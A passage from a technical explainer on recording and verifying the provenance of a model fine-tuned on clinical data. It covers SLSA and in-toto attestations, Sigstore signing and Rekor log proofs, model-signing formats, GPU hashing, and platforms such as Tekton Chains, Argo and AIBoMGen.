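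The firm, as the platform's customer, chooses the external parameters. SLSA treats these as untrusted, so the verifier has to compare them with what it expected and should reject any it does not recognise. The platform sets the internal parameters, which are optional, and the verifier need not check them because it already trusts the platform. The verifier bases that trust on `builder.id`, which represents everything that must be trustworthy for the record to be accurate, including the platform's software, hardware and staff. The predicate therefore gives little assurance to a hospital that suspects the platform operator.

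Another difficulty is specific to training. The third SLSA build level requires the external parameters to be complete, meaning that the customer has no other way to influence the build, but it requires only a best effort at listing dependencies. This is reasonable for ordinary software, since a build may fetch hundreds of small packages. For a model, however, the dependencies include the training data, so a platform could omit a shard from the list and still conform. One remedy is for the training service to accept a dataset only by the digest of a file listing all 400 shards. The digest then becomes an external parameter, although someone still has to check that the program read every shard on the list.

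Most training facts fit somewhere.

| Training fact | Field | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Digests of the shards, open model and code | `resolvedDependencies` | The list may be incomplete |
| Container image | Address in `externalParameters`, digest in `resolvedDependencies` | Libraries that the script downloads during the run need entries of their own |
| Seed, learning rate, batch size, passes requested | `externalParameters`, or a settings file listed by digest | These are the requested values |
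| Accelerator and driver | `internalParameters` | The verifier takes them on trust |
| Training log | `byproducts` | The verifier needs a copy of the log to learn anything from it |
| Passes completed, order in which the program read the data | No standard field | |
| Permission to use the patient records | No standard field | |

The example keeps the seed and other settings in `run.json`, as SLSA advises. The hospital can then check one digest instead of dozens of parameters, but it needs a copy of the file to see the settings.

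### Claims that need their own predicate

A platform can add its own fields, such as `gpuplatform_passesCompleted`, to the SLSA predicate, using a prefix to avoid clashes. Under SLSA, ignoring such a field should never turn a rejection into an acceptance. The hospital may require that `gpuplatform_passesCompleted` equals 3, because a statement without the field then fails. It should not rely on a field like `gpuplatform_runInterrupted` to reject bad runs, because a verifier that doesn't recognize the field would accept them.

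For more than a field or two, a separate predicate is cleaner. The platform could sign a second statement with the same four model files as its subject and this in place of the SLSA predicate:

```
"predicateType": "https://gpu-platform.example/training-run/v1",
"predicate": {
  "seed": 1207,
  "learningRate": "2e-5",
  "batchSize": 64,
  "passesRequested": 3,
  "passesCompleted": 3,
  "shardsRead": 400,
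  "readOrder": {"sha256": "c15e7a..."}
}
```

The last field is the digest of a file listing the batches in the order the program read them. The data team could likewise sign a statement about the shards, with a predicate for the firm's legal basis for holding the records.

The in-toto project keeps a catalogue of predicates vetted by its maintainers, covering links, SLSA provenance, test results, vulnerability scans, software inventories, releases and a few other subjects. According to GitLab, release 1.2.0 added predicates for a simple verification result and an SPDX 3 inventory. None of the catalogue's predicates is designed for a training run or a dataset. The SPDX 3 predicate comes closest because SPDX can describe datasets and models, but it lists parts and doesn't record what happened during the run.

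Anyone can propose a new predicate to the maintainers by following in-toto's published guidelines, but no one needs their approval to use one. In *Agentic process evidence*, the software company JFrog defined its own predicate for the work of AI coding agents and put it inside an ordinary Statement v1. Existing tools can check the statement's signature and digests, but they cannot evaluate its claim until someone adds support for the predicate's schema. If each training platform invents its own predicate, the hospital will need a different set of checks for every supplier.

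### Many statements and one policy

In a guest post on SLSA's site, in-toto maintainers show how several statements can describe one software release. Their example has six: a link for fetching the source code, a code review, a test result, SLSA provenance for the build, a trace of the files the build opened, and a description of the compiler's security settings. The first three concern a commit, and the other three the finished program. The provenance connects the two groups because its subject is the program and its dependencies include the commit.

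The file trace would be useful in training because it could list the shards that the program actually opened, while the provenance lists those that the platform reports supplying. The two records are independent only if someone other than the platform controls the monitor.

Separate statements are easier to produce than link records governed by one layout. An evaluator who tests the model six months after release can sign a result without asking the security lead to add a step to the layout. But a collection of statements lacks the layout's requirements for which records must exist, whose keys may sign each one, and which digests must match.

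Suppose the hospital installs a tool that checks every signature and confirms that the subject digests match the files it downloaded, and nobody writes further rules. If someone swaps shard 217 before training, the tool reports success because no rule requires it to compare the data team's digests with the platform's. It also reports success if the firm never had the model evaluated, because no rule requires an evaluation statement. It may also accept a provenance statement signed by a stranger.

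The hospital needs a policy to replace the layout. In words, it might require that:

1. the GPU platform's signing identity has signed SLSA provenance covering all four model files, with the expected `builder.id`;
2. the provenance lists exactly 400 shards, each with a digest from a statement signed by the data team;
3. the external parameters are the five expected ones, with the expected values;
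4. the evaluator has signed a passing result for the same four digests.

The first rule pairs a signer with a builder, as SLSA requires, because a platform that may attest to its own runs should not be able to attest to another platform's.

The firm writes the layout, but the hospital can write this policy itself. The tools are less mature, however. In-toto's proposed enhancements include layouts that can check statements and their attributes, and the new layout schema was still under development when the maintainers wrote their post.

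A hospital without the staff for this could rely on someone else's check. SLSA defines a verification summary, a signed statement in which a verifier records the artifact, the digest of the policy it applied, the statements it examined and the result. The hospital then checks only one signature, but it must trust whoever signed the summary and should still read the policy.

### Keys that last for years and keys that last for minutes

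Every party in the invented pipeline holds a long-lived private key that it must keep secret for years, and the hospital needs an authentic copy of each matching public key. Secrets can be stolen from automated systems, as LiteLLM's publishing passwords were.

Sigstore, a free signing service that the Linux Foundation supports, replaces the stored key with an identity that the signer already has. If the GPU platform used it, signing would go like this:

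1. The platform's signing service asks an identity provider, such as GitHub or Google, for an identity token. This is a short-lived signed message that names the account or automated workflow making the request.
2. The service generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to that identity.
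4. The service signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. The service submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which returns a signed time and proof of the entry.

PyPI's documentation examines a real signed statement for version 4.0.0 of a demonstration package. The signing certificate was valid for ten minutes, from 22:37:07 to 22:47:07 on 6 November 2024, and names a specific release workflow and its GitHub repository. Rekor recorded the entry at 22:37:08. The predicate is empty because the certificate already identifies the publisher and PyPI had no other information to include.

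The certificate for that package has long expired. The log's timestamp shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid, so the log is part of the verification as well as a public archive.

| | Long-lived key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer must protect | The private key, for as long as it is in use | The account or workflow that can obtain a token |
| What the hospital must know | Each signer's public key | Sigstore's root certificate and each signer's expected identity |
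| Who else could enable a forgery | Whoever distributes the public keys | The identity provider and Fulcio |
| What happens after a theft | Honest records signed with the key need new signatures | The hospital can reject signatures from the period of the theft and keep the rest |
| Whether outsiders can see misuse | Only if they come across the forged file | Yes, if the verifier insists on a log entry and someone watches the log |

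Like Sigstore, the OpenPubkey system described in *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) ties single-use keys to identity providers, but it needs less infrastructure. Docker used it to sign its official images. The practitioners interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) valued Sigstore particularly for its log and its compatibility with other tools, but also reported difficulties using it.

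The hospital has to decide how precisely to specify an identity. PyPI accepts a publish statement only from the exact workflow registered for the package. It accepts SLSA provenance from any workflow in the same repository, because projects often build and publish in separate workflows. Someone who can add a workflow to the repository could therefore sign provenance that PyPI accepts, and PyPI suggests that users apply their own stricter rules.

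### Proving that an entry is in the log

Rekor keeps its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry.

Suppose a toy hash function combines a left value L and a right value R by computing 3L + 7R and keeping the last two digits. Suppose also that the log holds four entries whose hashes are 12, 45, 83 and 30, and the third belongs to the train statement.

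```
            66
          /    \
       51        59
      /  \      /  \
    12    45  83    30
```

The left pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, and keeping the last two digits leaves 51. The right pair gives 3 × 83 + 7 × 30 = 459, which leaves 59. Combining these the same way gives 3 × 51 + 7 × 59 = 566, so the root is 66. The log signs the root together with the number of entries.

To prove to the hospital that the train statement is in the log, the platform supplies just two values, 30 and 51, with their positions. The hospital computes the entry's hash itself and gets 83. It combines 83 with 30 to get 59, then 51 with 59 to get 66, which matches the signed root. If someone had altered the entry so that it hashed to 84, the same steps would give 62 and then 87, and the proof would fail. Anyone could forge a proof with this toy function by solving a simple equation, but nobody knows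 a practical way to forge one with SHA-256.

The number of values in a proof grows very slowly with the size of the log, because each value represents a whole branch of the tree. When PyPI's example entered the log, the tree had 25,232,885 entries. A proof in a tree of that size needs at most 25 values. The proof for PyPI's example has 12 because the entry was third from the end, where the branches are short.

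An inclusion proof covers only one moment. A log operator could later delete an entry, rebuild the tree and sign a new root. Consistency proofs make such changes detectable. Suppose a monitor has saved the root 66 for four entries, and the log then adds two more, which hash to 20 and 71. These combine to 57, and the new root is the last two digits of 3 × 66 + 7 × 57 = 597, which are 97. The operator sends the monitor 57, and the monitor combines it with its saved 66. The result matches the new root, so the old tree is intact inside the new one. If the operator had replaced the third entry in the meantime, the first four would no longer combine to 66, and with a real hash function the operator could not find a value that combines with 66 to give the new root.

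The operator's only remaining way to cheat is to show the hospital one tree and everyone else another. Each tree would look consistent by itself, so the hospital and the monitors can detect the deception only by comparing the signed roots they have seen.

### Watching for misuse

A consistent log can contain fraudulent entries. If an attacker steals the platform's signing identity and uses it to sign a false statement, Rekor will record the statement like any other. People can detect the theft only if someone who knows what the platform really signed checks the log.

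Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* describes how to run its rekor-monitor program every hour to check that the log is consistent. The program searches for particular identities only if the user lists them. An alert can arrive an hour late, which is a long delay when malicious packages are available only briefly, as in March 2026, when the malicious LiteLLM packages were on PyPI for about two and a half hours.

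Monitoring appears to have lagged well behind signing. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work, funded by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), to make rekor-monitor ready for production use. By then, PyPI and npm, the public index for JavaScript packages, already supported Sigstore signatures. OpenSSF's *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* advises software producers to monitor the log directly and offers researchers a searchable copy. Researchers can use the dataset to count the identities that sign artifacts, but they can't tell from it how many of the owners monitor the log.

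A monitor can also see only limited information. PyPI's example entry contains the signature, the certificate and digests of the envelope and payload, but not the statement itself. The platform would learn from an alert that its identity had signed something, and would then have to compare the digest with a list of its genuine statements. The firm would have more trouble if the platform signed every customer's runs under one identity, because the firm could not tell from the log which entries were for statements about its own model.

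Two incidents in 2026 show attackers using genuine signing identities. In May, an attacker published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026) explains that the attacker first got malicious code into a cache used by the project's release workflow. The code searched the memory of the machine running the workflow, found the identity token and published directly to npm, bypassing the workflow's conditions for a release. Fulcio issued a certificate because the token was real. The packages carried valid provenance that pointed to the correct repository, workflow and branch.

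According to Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, an attack on 1 June compromised at least 32 packages in a Red Hat namespace on npm, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. The attacker had taken over an employee's GitHub account and used it to push malicious commits outside the normal history of several repositories, where no reviewer saw them. The attacker then triggered the ordinary workflows, which built and signed the packages with entirely accurate provenance.

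A policy that required both provenance and a code review statement for the exact commit, signed by a second person, could have stopped the Red Hat packages, because no such review statement existed. It is harder to see which additional statement would have exposed the TanStack packages, because their provenance named a legitimate source. A monitor might have prompted a maintainer to question the release of 84 packages, but only after npm had published them.

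An attack much like the TanStack attack is possible in training. The script `train.py` loads many outside libraries, and if the platform's identity token is in the same memory, any of them could use it to sign a false record of the run. So the signing service has to run where the customer's job cannot reach it.

### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature on the train statement shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. If the platform used Sigstore, the hospital also knows that Fulcio accepted a token for the platform's identity, and that the signature existed by the time recorded in the log. Someone other than the owner may have used that identity, as TanStack's maintainers found.

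A signed claim can still be false. A platform that ran one pass could sign `"passesCompleted": 3`, and one that trained on 410 shards could list 400. *Agentic process evidence* makes the same point about coding agents, noting that a valid signature does not show that the signer included every relevant fact or that the facts in the payload are correct. A log entry does not verify the claim either, because Rekor does not observe the training run.

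The log does make a false statement riskier for whoever signs it, because it records when the claim was made. If the firm later discovers from its bill or the platform's own files that the run made only one pass, it can show what the platform claimed and when. The firm can do this only if it kept the statement itself, since the log holds only the digest.

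## Hashing datasets, checkpoints and models

A software package is usually a small file that its maintainers publish once and users download whole, so a single digest works well. Training data is harder to hash this way. A dataset of 400 shards needs 400 digests and a check that none is missing. A program that streams a shard from remote storage starts using the first records before the last ones arrive, but it cannot verify the shard against an ordinary digest until it has read the whole file. A training run may also save dozens of checkpoints, each at least as large as the finished model.

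As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out, signing every file separately lets users mix signed files that do not belong together. Someone could combine the weights from a new release with the configuration file from an old one, and both signatures would be valid. Signing the whole model as one block prevents this, but a one-line change to the configuration then requires hashing many gigabytes again.

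### One hash, a list or a tree

To get a single hash, the data team would join the 400 shards end to end and hash them as one file. SHA-256 combines each block of input with the result so far, so several processor cores cannot share the work.

A manifest is a list of file paths and digests signed as a unit. The team can hash many files at once, and a verifier can check any one of them against the list.

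A Merkle tree, the structure that Rekor uses for its log, replaces the list with a single root. Each leaf is the digest of one shard. The tree is simplest when the number of leaves is a power of two, so the team would add 112 agreed filler values to the 400 shard digests to make 512, or 2⁹, leaves. Nine rounds of hashing in pairs then produce the root. To prove that shard 217 belongs to the dataset, the team supplies one sibling digest for each round. The first is the digest of shard 216, the second covers shards 218 and 219, and the third covers shards 220 to 223. The ninth covers shards 256 to 399 and all the filler. At 32 bytes per digest, the proof is 288 bytes.

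| | One hash over everything | Manifest | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work after one shard changes | Hash up to 40 GB again | Hash 100 MB and replace one entry | Hash 100 MB and recompute nine parents |
| What a verifier needs to check one shard | The other 399 shards | All 400 digests, 12.8 KB | Nine digests, 288 bytes |
| Parallel hashing | No | Yes | Yes |

At this scale, a manifest is better than a tree. A tree would save only 12 KB, and an engineer can read a manifest to see which file differs. A tree becomes useful when there are millions of pieces, because the manifest would then be large.

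In a 2024 conference talk, *Guardians of the Dataverse*, Kautz proposed using a compromise called Terrapin with in-toto. Terrapin cuts a dataset into 2 MB chunks, hashes each one and stores the digests in a file. It then treats that file as a new dataset and repeats the process until one digest remains. A petabyte of data produces 16 GB of digests, which produce 256 KB of digests and then a single 32-byte digest. To check one gigabyte from the middle, a verifier fetches about 2.3 MB of digests. A tree that combined digests in pairs would need less than 1 KB to prove any single chunk, but it would have 29 levels instead of three. Small chunks also let a program that streams the data check each 2 MB before using it.

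A manifest or a tree saves work when the firm freezes most of the model's layers and trains only a few. If each layer has its own digest, an auditor can confirm that the frozen layers still match the open model. Both save little work on checkpoints from ordinary fine-tuning, because almost every weight changes between one checkpoint and the next.

### How long hashing takes

The invented pipeline has to hash a 40 GB dataset and a 14 GB model, 54 GB in total. Sigstore timed an early version of its model-signing tool on Falcon-7B, an open model that is also 14 GB. The last column scales those times in proportion to size.

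| Machine and method | Time to sign 14 GB | Estimate for 54 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual processors, basic method | 12.2 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 48 virtual processors, 1 GB pieces in parallel | 2.1 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 2 virtual processors, 4 GB of memory | 2 minutes 4 seconds | 8 minutes |

The basic method processed about 1.15 GB per second. The figures are rough because Sigstore ran each test once and included signing time, which was about a second even for a tiny file. Parallel hashing barely helped on the small machine, probably because the disk could not deliver data any faster.

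The train step ran for 18 hours and 41 minutes, so 47 seconds of hashing would add less than 0.1%. Hashing checkpoints would take longer. If the platform saved a 14 GB checkpoint every 15 minutes, it would hash about a terabyte in total, which would take 15 minutes on the large machine and two and a half hours on the small one. A checkpoint from which a run can resume also holds the optimiser's state and can be several times larger than the model. The platform could hash checkpoints in the background while training continues, or sign only those it intends to keep.

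### The OpenSSF model-signing format

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing a whole directory of model files at once. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a standard for models of any type and size. The release manager in the example could use the main OMS tool, Sigstore's `model_signing`, as follows.

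1. The tool goes through the model's directory and lists its files. It leaves out Git's own files by default, along with any paths that the release manager excludes.
2. It hashes each file, either whole or in pieces, to produce a manifest. SHA-256, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 are all available.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement.
4. It signs the statement in a DSSE envelope, with a Sigstore identity, a certificate, an ordinary private key or a key held in a hardware device.
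5. It writes the envelope to a separate file, `model.sig` by default, together with the certificate or other material needed to check it. The model's own files stay as they were.

According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, the documentation for the tool, a custom predicate identifies the model's components. A shortened statement for the fine-tuned model would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
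  "subject": [
    { "name": "model", "digest": {"sha256": "e90c5b..."} }
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": { "method": "files", "hash_type": "sha256",
                       "ignore_paths": [".git", ...] },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "part-1", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "91b3dd..." },
      ...
    ]
  }
}
```

The OMS statement's subject is one digest that the tool computes from all the file digests. This complicates the hospital's policy because the GPU platform's provenance statement has the four model files as its subjects. A program that matches statements by subject will not connect the two, so it has to compare the digests inside the OMS predicate. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package's description page, still says that the subjects list the files, which appears to describe an older layout.

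To verify the release, the hospital's copy of the tool checks the signature and the signer's identity, rehashes the files as the statement specifies, and compares the resulting manifest with the signed one.

| What the hospital receives | Result |
|---|---|
| One byte differs in a weight file | Rejected |
| A listed file is missing or has a new name | Rejected |
| A different identity signed the manifest | Rejected |
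| The directory contains an extra file | Rejected, unless the hospital chose to ignore unsigned files |
| A file that the release manager excluded has changed | Accepted |
| All the files come from an older signed release | Accepted |

Red Hat tested the missing-file case by deleting `config.json` from a signed copy of IBM's Granite model, and verification failed.

The option to ignore unsigned files is risky because some model-loading programs run Python code found in the model's directory, and an attacker could add a Python file there without changing the weights. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, since version 1.1.0 the signature records which files the signer left out, and the verifier can skip them automatically. The hospital should read that list because the signer chose which files would go unchecked.

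The same release notes describe a serious bug in version 1.0. When verification failed, the command-line tool still reported a pass and returned a success code, so a script at the hospital would have installed the altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed this, but it is still sensible to test any installation with a deliberately damaged model.

Sigstore lists 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025, as the latest version. The package page labels the software alpha, although the release notes call 1.0 the first stable release.

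Signed manifests for machine learning predate OMS. In 2021, *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, proposed VAMP, which adapted a Microsoft system for authenticating images and video. A VAMP manifest can cover a dataset, software or a model, and it can link to the manifests of whatever the object came from. The manifest of a fine-tuned model, for example, would link to those of the open model and the training data. An OMS signature contains no such links, although Maruseac and colleagues hoped to add training data sources and other details later.

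### Who signs models this way

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company calls itself the first major model hub to offer signatures. One of its examples is a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but a user who wants to know whether they match Meta's release needs a statement from Meta.

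NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the public certificate from NGC's own web address, so someone who controlled the catalogue might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together. A careful user would save the certificate once and compare it with a copy from another source.

IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore with an IBM identity. IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses. NVIDIA has also extended the OMS format beyond models to agent skills, which are directories of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load (*Verify Signed Agent Skills*).

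These publishers sign models that they distribute themselves. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of version 1.0, proposed a wider arrangement in which hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face would check signatures on upload, and training libraries would sign a model whenever a program saved it. Signing on save would leave less time for someone to alter the files first, but it could not correct anything that had gone wrong before the save. Google (2025) said that signing lets users trust a model if they assume that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised, but that assumption is a large part of what is in doubt for the hospital.

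### Hashing on the GPU

Training programs increasingly load data straight from storage into GPU memory to save time. Ordinary signing tools run on the CPU, so this data never passes through them. The system in *Sentry* therefore hashes models and datasets on the GPU as they arrive.

For a model, it divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and has a GPU thread hash each block. It then combines the digests in a Merkle tree. PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, so the developers tried three ways of reading them. Copying all the layers into one continuous area doubled the memory needed. Hashing each layer separately gave a digest per layer but was usually the slowest. Reading the layers in place, using a lookup table, was fastest in most tests and used only 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model.

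The developers compared hashing on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with Sigstore's ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor. The largest of the five models was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters.

| Test | Speed-up over the main processor |
|---|---|
| Models with SHA-256, all three methods | 1.1 to 30 times |
| GPT2-XL with SHA3, best method | 269 times |
| Full data pipeline, CIFAR-10 images | Up to 27 times |
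| Full data pipeline, HellaSwag text | Up to 10 times |

The SHA-256 figures matter most because in-toto records normally use that function. The GPU's gains are smaller for SHA-256 because modern processors have special instructions for it. The baseline was weak, since it hashed the model sequentially and left most of the 64 cores idle. Sigstore's parallel method was almost six times faster than its basic one on 48 virtual processors, so a fairer comparison would probably shrink the GPU's lead considerably. The better argument for hashing on the GPU is that it covers data that bypasses the main processor.

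*Sentry* also reports a speed-up of up to 180 times for datasets, but only for the time-critical phases of authentication. The speed-ups for the full pipeline are smaller, and they include gains from moving other work, such as resizing images, to the GPU. With batches of 32 examples, authentication on the GPU took 13 per cent of the pipeline's time for CIFAR-10 and 5 per cent for HellaSwag, compared with 41 and 76 per cent on the CPU. Both datasets are small. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are about 150 MB of raw data, a tiny fraction of the size of the clinical dataset.

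Training programs usually shuffle their data, so the dataset check can't depend on the order of the examples. The system hashes each example and adds the digests in a way that gives the same total in any order. It keeps a separate total for each data provider and compares it with the signed value after the last batch. A falsified note would therefore go undetected until the program had trained on it. Three passes take under 19 hours, so the firm could lose about six hours of training before the first check failed. Checking each shard against a manifest before using it would avoid this.

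A digest of weights in GPU memory also differs from a digest of the file they came from, even when the weights are identical. The hospital could not check the in-memory digest against an OMS manifest, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how to compute it.

### Between the digest and the training run

A correct digest is useful only if the training program used the bytes that were hashed. Several things can cause the program to use different bytes without anyone breaking the hash function.

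Some datasets are lists of web links, and each user downloads the images or pages. The digest of such a list still matches when the content behind a link changes. *Sentry* cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who showed that an attacker could buy an expired domain on such a list and serve different content to later users. The firm should therefore hash what it downloads and keep a copy. A dataset's creator can also publish a digest for each item, although a mismatch may only mean that a website resized its pictures.

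Preprocessing causes a different problem, because many programs crop images, convert text to tokens or replace words at random during training. The system in *Sentry* hashes the data before these transformations, and so would the GPU platform in the example. An attacker who changed the transformation code could therefore feed the model altered notes from genuine shards. To detect this, the record has to include digests of that code and its libraries, plus any random seeds. Alternatively, the data team could preprocess the data in a separate step and sign the result, though this requires storing another copy.

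Shard digests also don't record the order in which the program read the data, which affects the final weights. A seed may be enough to reconstruct the order if the software and the number of parallel data loaders stay the same. Otherwise, the platform has to save the list whose digest goes in the `readOrder` field. For a dataset of 10 million notes, four-byte positions for three passes would take 120 MB. Stokes and colleagues considered hashing every small batch separately, but found that the dataset's creator would have to compute a new set of hashes for each batch size a user might choose.

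The most serious problem is the delay between hashing and use, because in-toto-run hashes the materials before it starts the command. If the platform hashes all 400 shards at 08:00 and the program first opens shard 217 at 11:00, anyone who can write to the storage in between can replace that shard and restore the original afterwards. The signed record would still list the original digest and the MATCH rule would pass, but the model would have learned from the replacement. The program also reads each shard three times, so an attacker could wait for the second pass.

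The platform can reduce this risk by copying the shards to storage that nobody can modify during the run, though its administrators may be able to override that protection. It can also hash each shard as the program reads it and pass on the same bytes from memory instead of rereading the file. Stokes and colleagues proposed checking most datasets once before training and checking streamed data continuously. In the example, continuous checks would take less than two minutes, because three passes read 120 GB and hashing runs at 1.15 GB per second. An attacker who controls the machine could still change the data in memory after the check.

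The hospital has the same problem, because it might verify the model in a shared folder on Monday and load it from there a month later. *Sentry* mentions an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models, and an insider like that could alter files long after they passed a check. Sigstore's early tool verified 14 GB in about 12 seconds on the larger machine, which is fast enough for the hospital to repeat the check every time it loads the model.

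## A training platform that records its own runs

A list of digests is only as reliable as the program that writes it. Suppose the firm rents a bare GPU machine, and its engineers start the training script through in-toto-run, with the script, the tool and a signing key all in the same container. Whoever controls the script could then falsify the record without much skill. The script could download ten extra shards that the tool never hashed, replace the tool with a version that records whatever the firm likes, or use the key to sign a record of its own.

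The alternative is a separate service that monitors the run from outside and signs with a key the script cannot reach. SLSA calls the customer who defines a run the tenant, whom the platform treats as untrusted. Administrators manage the control plane, the part of the platform that starts each run and writes its provenance. In the invented pipeline, the firm is the tenant and the platform operator's staff are the administrators.

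### When the tenant can no longer forge the record

SLSA's build levels grade how hard it is for a tenant to produce a false record. Level 0 means that there is no record at all. The other three, as SLSA's *Build* summarises them, would apply to the train step like this:

| Level | Who writes the record | What the firm would need to forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Any automatic process, with or without a signature | Almost nothing |
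| Build L2 | A hosted platform, which also signs it | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| Build L3 | A hardened platform, with the key out of reach of the tenant's code | A vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

From SLSA Level 2 upwards, the signature protects the record after the run. Level 2 protects it much less during the run. The platform must have some control against tampering by tenants, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. Level 2 is meant to deter people who could lose their job or end up in court.

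At Level 3, a tenant cannot forge provenance without a real exploit. The signing key must be in a secure store that the tenant's code cannot read. Each run gets a fresh environment and may not influence another run, even within the same customer's project, or plant false entries in a cache that later runs use. The TanStack attackers used two such openings, a poisoned cache and an identity token in the build machine's memory. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, the slides of a talk for the security organisation OWASP, treats where signing happens as the dividing line and says that most teams who say "SLSA" mean Level 2.

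Two permissions in the Level 3 rules matter more for models than for ordinary software. One lets the control plane accept the names and digests of the output files from the tenant's own code. This does little harm with ordinary software, because a build could copy a file from elsewhere and output it anyway. In the invented pipeline, `train.py could` ignore all 400 shards, download finished weights from a server and save them as its result. The Level 3 record would still be accurate, because the platform ran the script and the script produced those weights as output, so the hospital would have to read the script to notice.

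Level 3 also allows a run to use the network, and SLSA lists a ban only as a possible future requirement. A script could therefore fetch more training data during the run without the record mentioning it, because SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies. At Level 2 the tenant may write that list, and the Level 3 text refers back to the Level 2 exceptions without clearly withdrawing this one. SLSA advises platforms to document which fields come from tenants. The hospital should ask a training platform for that document first, because one of those fields contains the shard digests.

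None of the levels removes the need to trust the platform's administrators. SLSA's guide to assessing platforms assumes that administrators can run any code on the platform, read its secret keys and log in to a run in progress. It suggests asking an operator how many employees have such access and whether sensitive actions need two people's approval. An operator can publish its own answers, or it can hire an auditor and need not publish the evidence.

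### Pipeline tools that watch from outside

Tekton is an open-source system for running pipelines on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Tekton Chains is a separate service that by default observes every run in the cluster, according to Tekton's *Supply Chain Security*. When a run ends, Chains takes a snapshot of Tekton's record of the run, converts it to SLSA provenance, then signs and uploads the result. Because Chains does the signing, the task does not have to handle the signing key.

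But Chains cannot detect which files a task used and produced. The task has to report them by writing their addresses and digests into results with special names, a method that Tekton's *SLSA Provenance* calls type hinting. The documentation's example has a step named `dummy-clone`, which prints the address of a code repository and a commit but fetches nothing. A second step prints the digest of a container image without building one. The example is only meant to show the syntax, but Chains would sign both reports. If the task is the training script, the firm is again supplying the most important entries in its own record.

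Tekton has begun work on signed task results, using an identity system called SPIRE, but describes the feature as not yet functional. Only the first of its four planned phases is complete. The design would let Chains detect a result altered after the task finished. It would not guarantee that the result is true, because the signing program accepts whatever the task's steps wrote.

*Demo 3* from OMLMD, a project that stores models and their metadata in container registries, applies Chains to training. A short Python script loads data, trains a model, computes its accuracy and pushes the model to a registry. Chains then signs the model and attaches provenance. According to the README of what appears to be the demonstration's code, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms (2024), the provenance includes the exact dataset. The example command names the dataset as `quay.io/mmortari/ml-iris:data`, but `data`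 is a tag that its owner can move to different content, so the name identifies the dataset exactly only alongside a digest.

The README also describes two attestations for the same model, one for the task and one for the whole pipeline. The pipeline attestation includes the results of every task. A hospital would want this version, since the task attestation leaves out anything that happened in other tasks. For simplicity, the demonstration signs with a long-lived key and does not use the Rekor log.

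Argo Workflows, another engine that runs machine-learning pipelines on Kubernetes, has no built-in equivalent of Chains. *ARGO-SLSA* (Thariq and Ekanayake, 2025) adds one without changing Argo itself. Its controller watches the same workflow objects as Argo but stores its notes in a separate part of each object, so the two programs do not overwrite each other. Argo keeps one object for the whole workflow and, unlike Tekton, none for each task, so the controller follows individual tasks through the containers that Argo starts for them. The controller signs with Sigstore's tools under its own identity, so a verifier can require its signature and refuse one from the workflow's author.

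The controller signs a workflow's outputs only if the workflow's author adds the line `argo.slsa.io/enable: "true"`, so an author with something to hide can leave it out. Thariq and Ekanayake tested their prototype on a small local cluster with unit tests and manually started workflows. The tests showed that the controller finds the right workflows and signs their outputs. Nobody tried to forge a record, and the tests don't establish a SLSA level.

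Thariq and Ekanayake also wrote that Chains reaches only Level 2, which Tekton (2023) had claimed for it under an older wording of the levels. That limit seems too low. According to SLSA (2024), IBM had offered a Level 3 platform built on Tekton and Chains since January 2024. Konflux's *Inspecting provenance and attestations* claims Level 3 for another Tekton-based system, in which Chains signs in a separate area from users' steps and every build gets its own short-lived containers. A level applies to a particular installation, including its settings and staff, so the same tool can be part of platforms at different levels.

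### AIBoMGen and its ban on user code

These tools let tenants run any code and try to observe it. AIBoMGen, an open-source prototype from Ghent University and the research institute imec, does not let tenants run code. They can upload files and choose settings, and the platform trains the model with its own program. The paper describing it, *AIBoMGen*, appeared in January 2026.

A job passes through the platform in this order:

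1. An engineer submits a dataset, a model definition and training settings to the API gateway. This is the only way in, and it offers no remote login.
2. A scheduler puts the job in a queue and assigns it to a worker. Several workers can process jobs at the same time.
3. The worker downloads the files and trains the model in an isolated Docker container. Meanwhile it records the settings, the container image, the use of computing resources, the logs and the scores.
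4. The worker computes a SHA-256 digest of every input and output and puts them in a signed in-toto link.
5. It generates an AIBOM in the CycloneDX format with a reference to the link, and signs that too.
6. It uploads everything to storage where only the platform can write. Customers read their own files through web addresses that expire.

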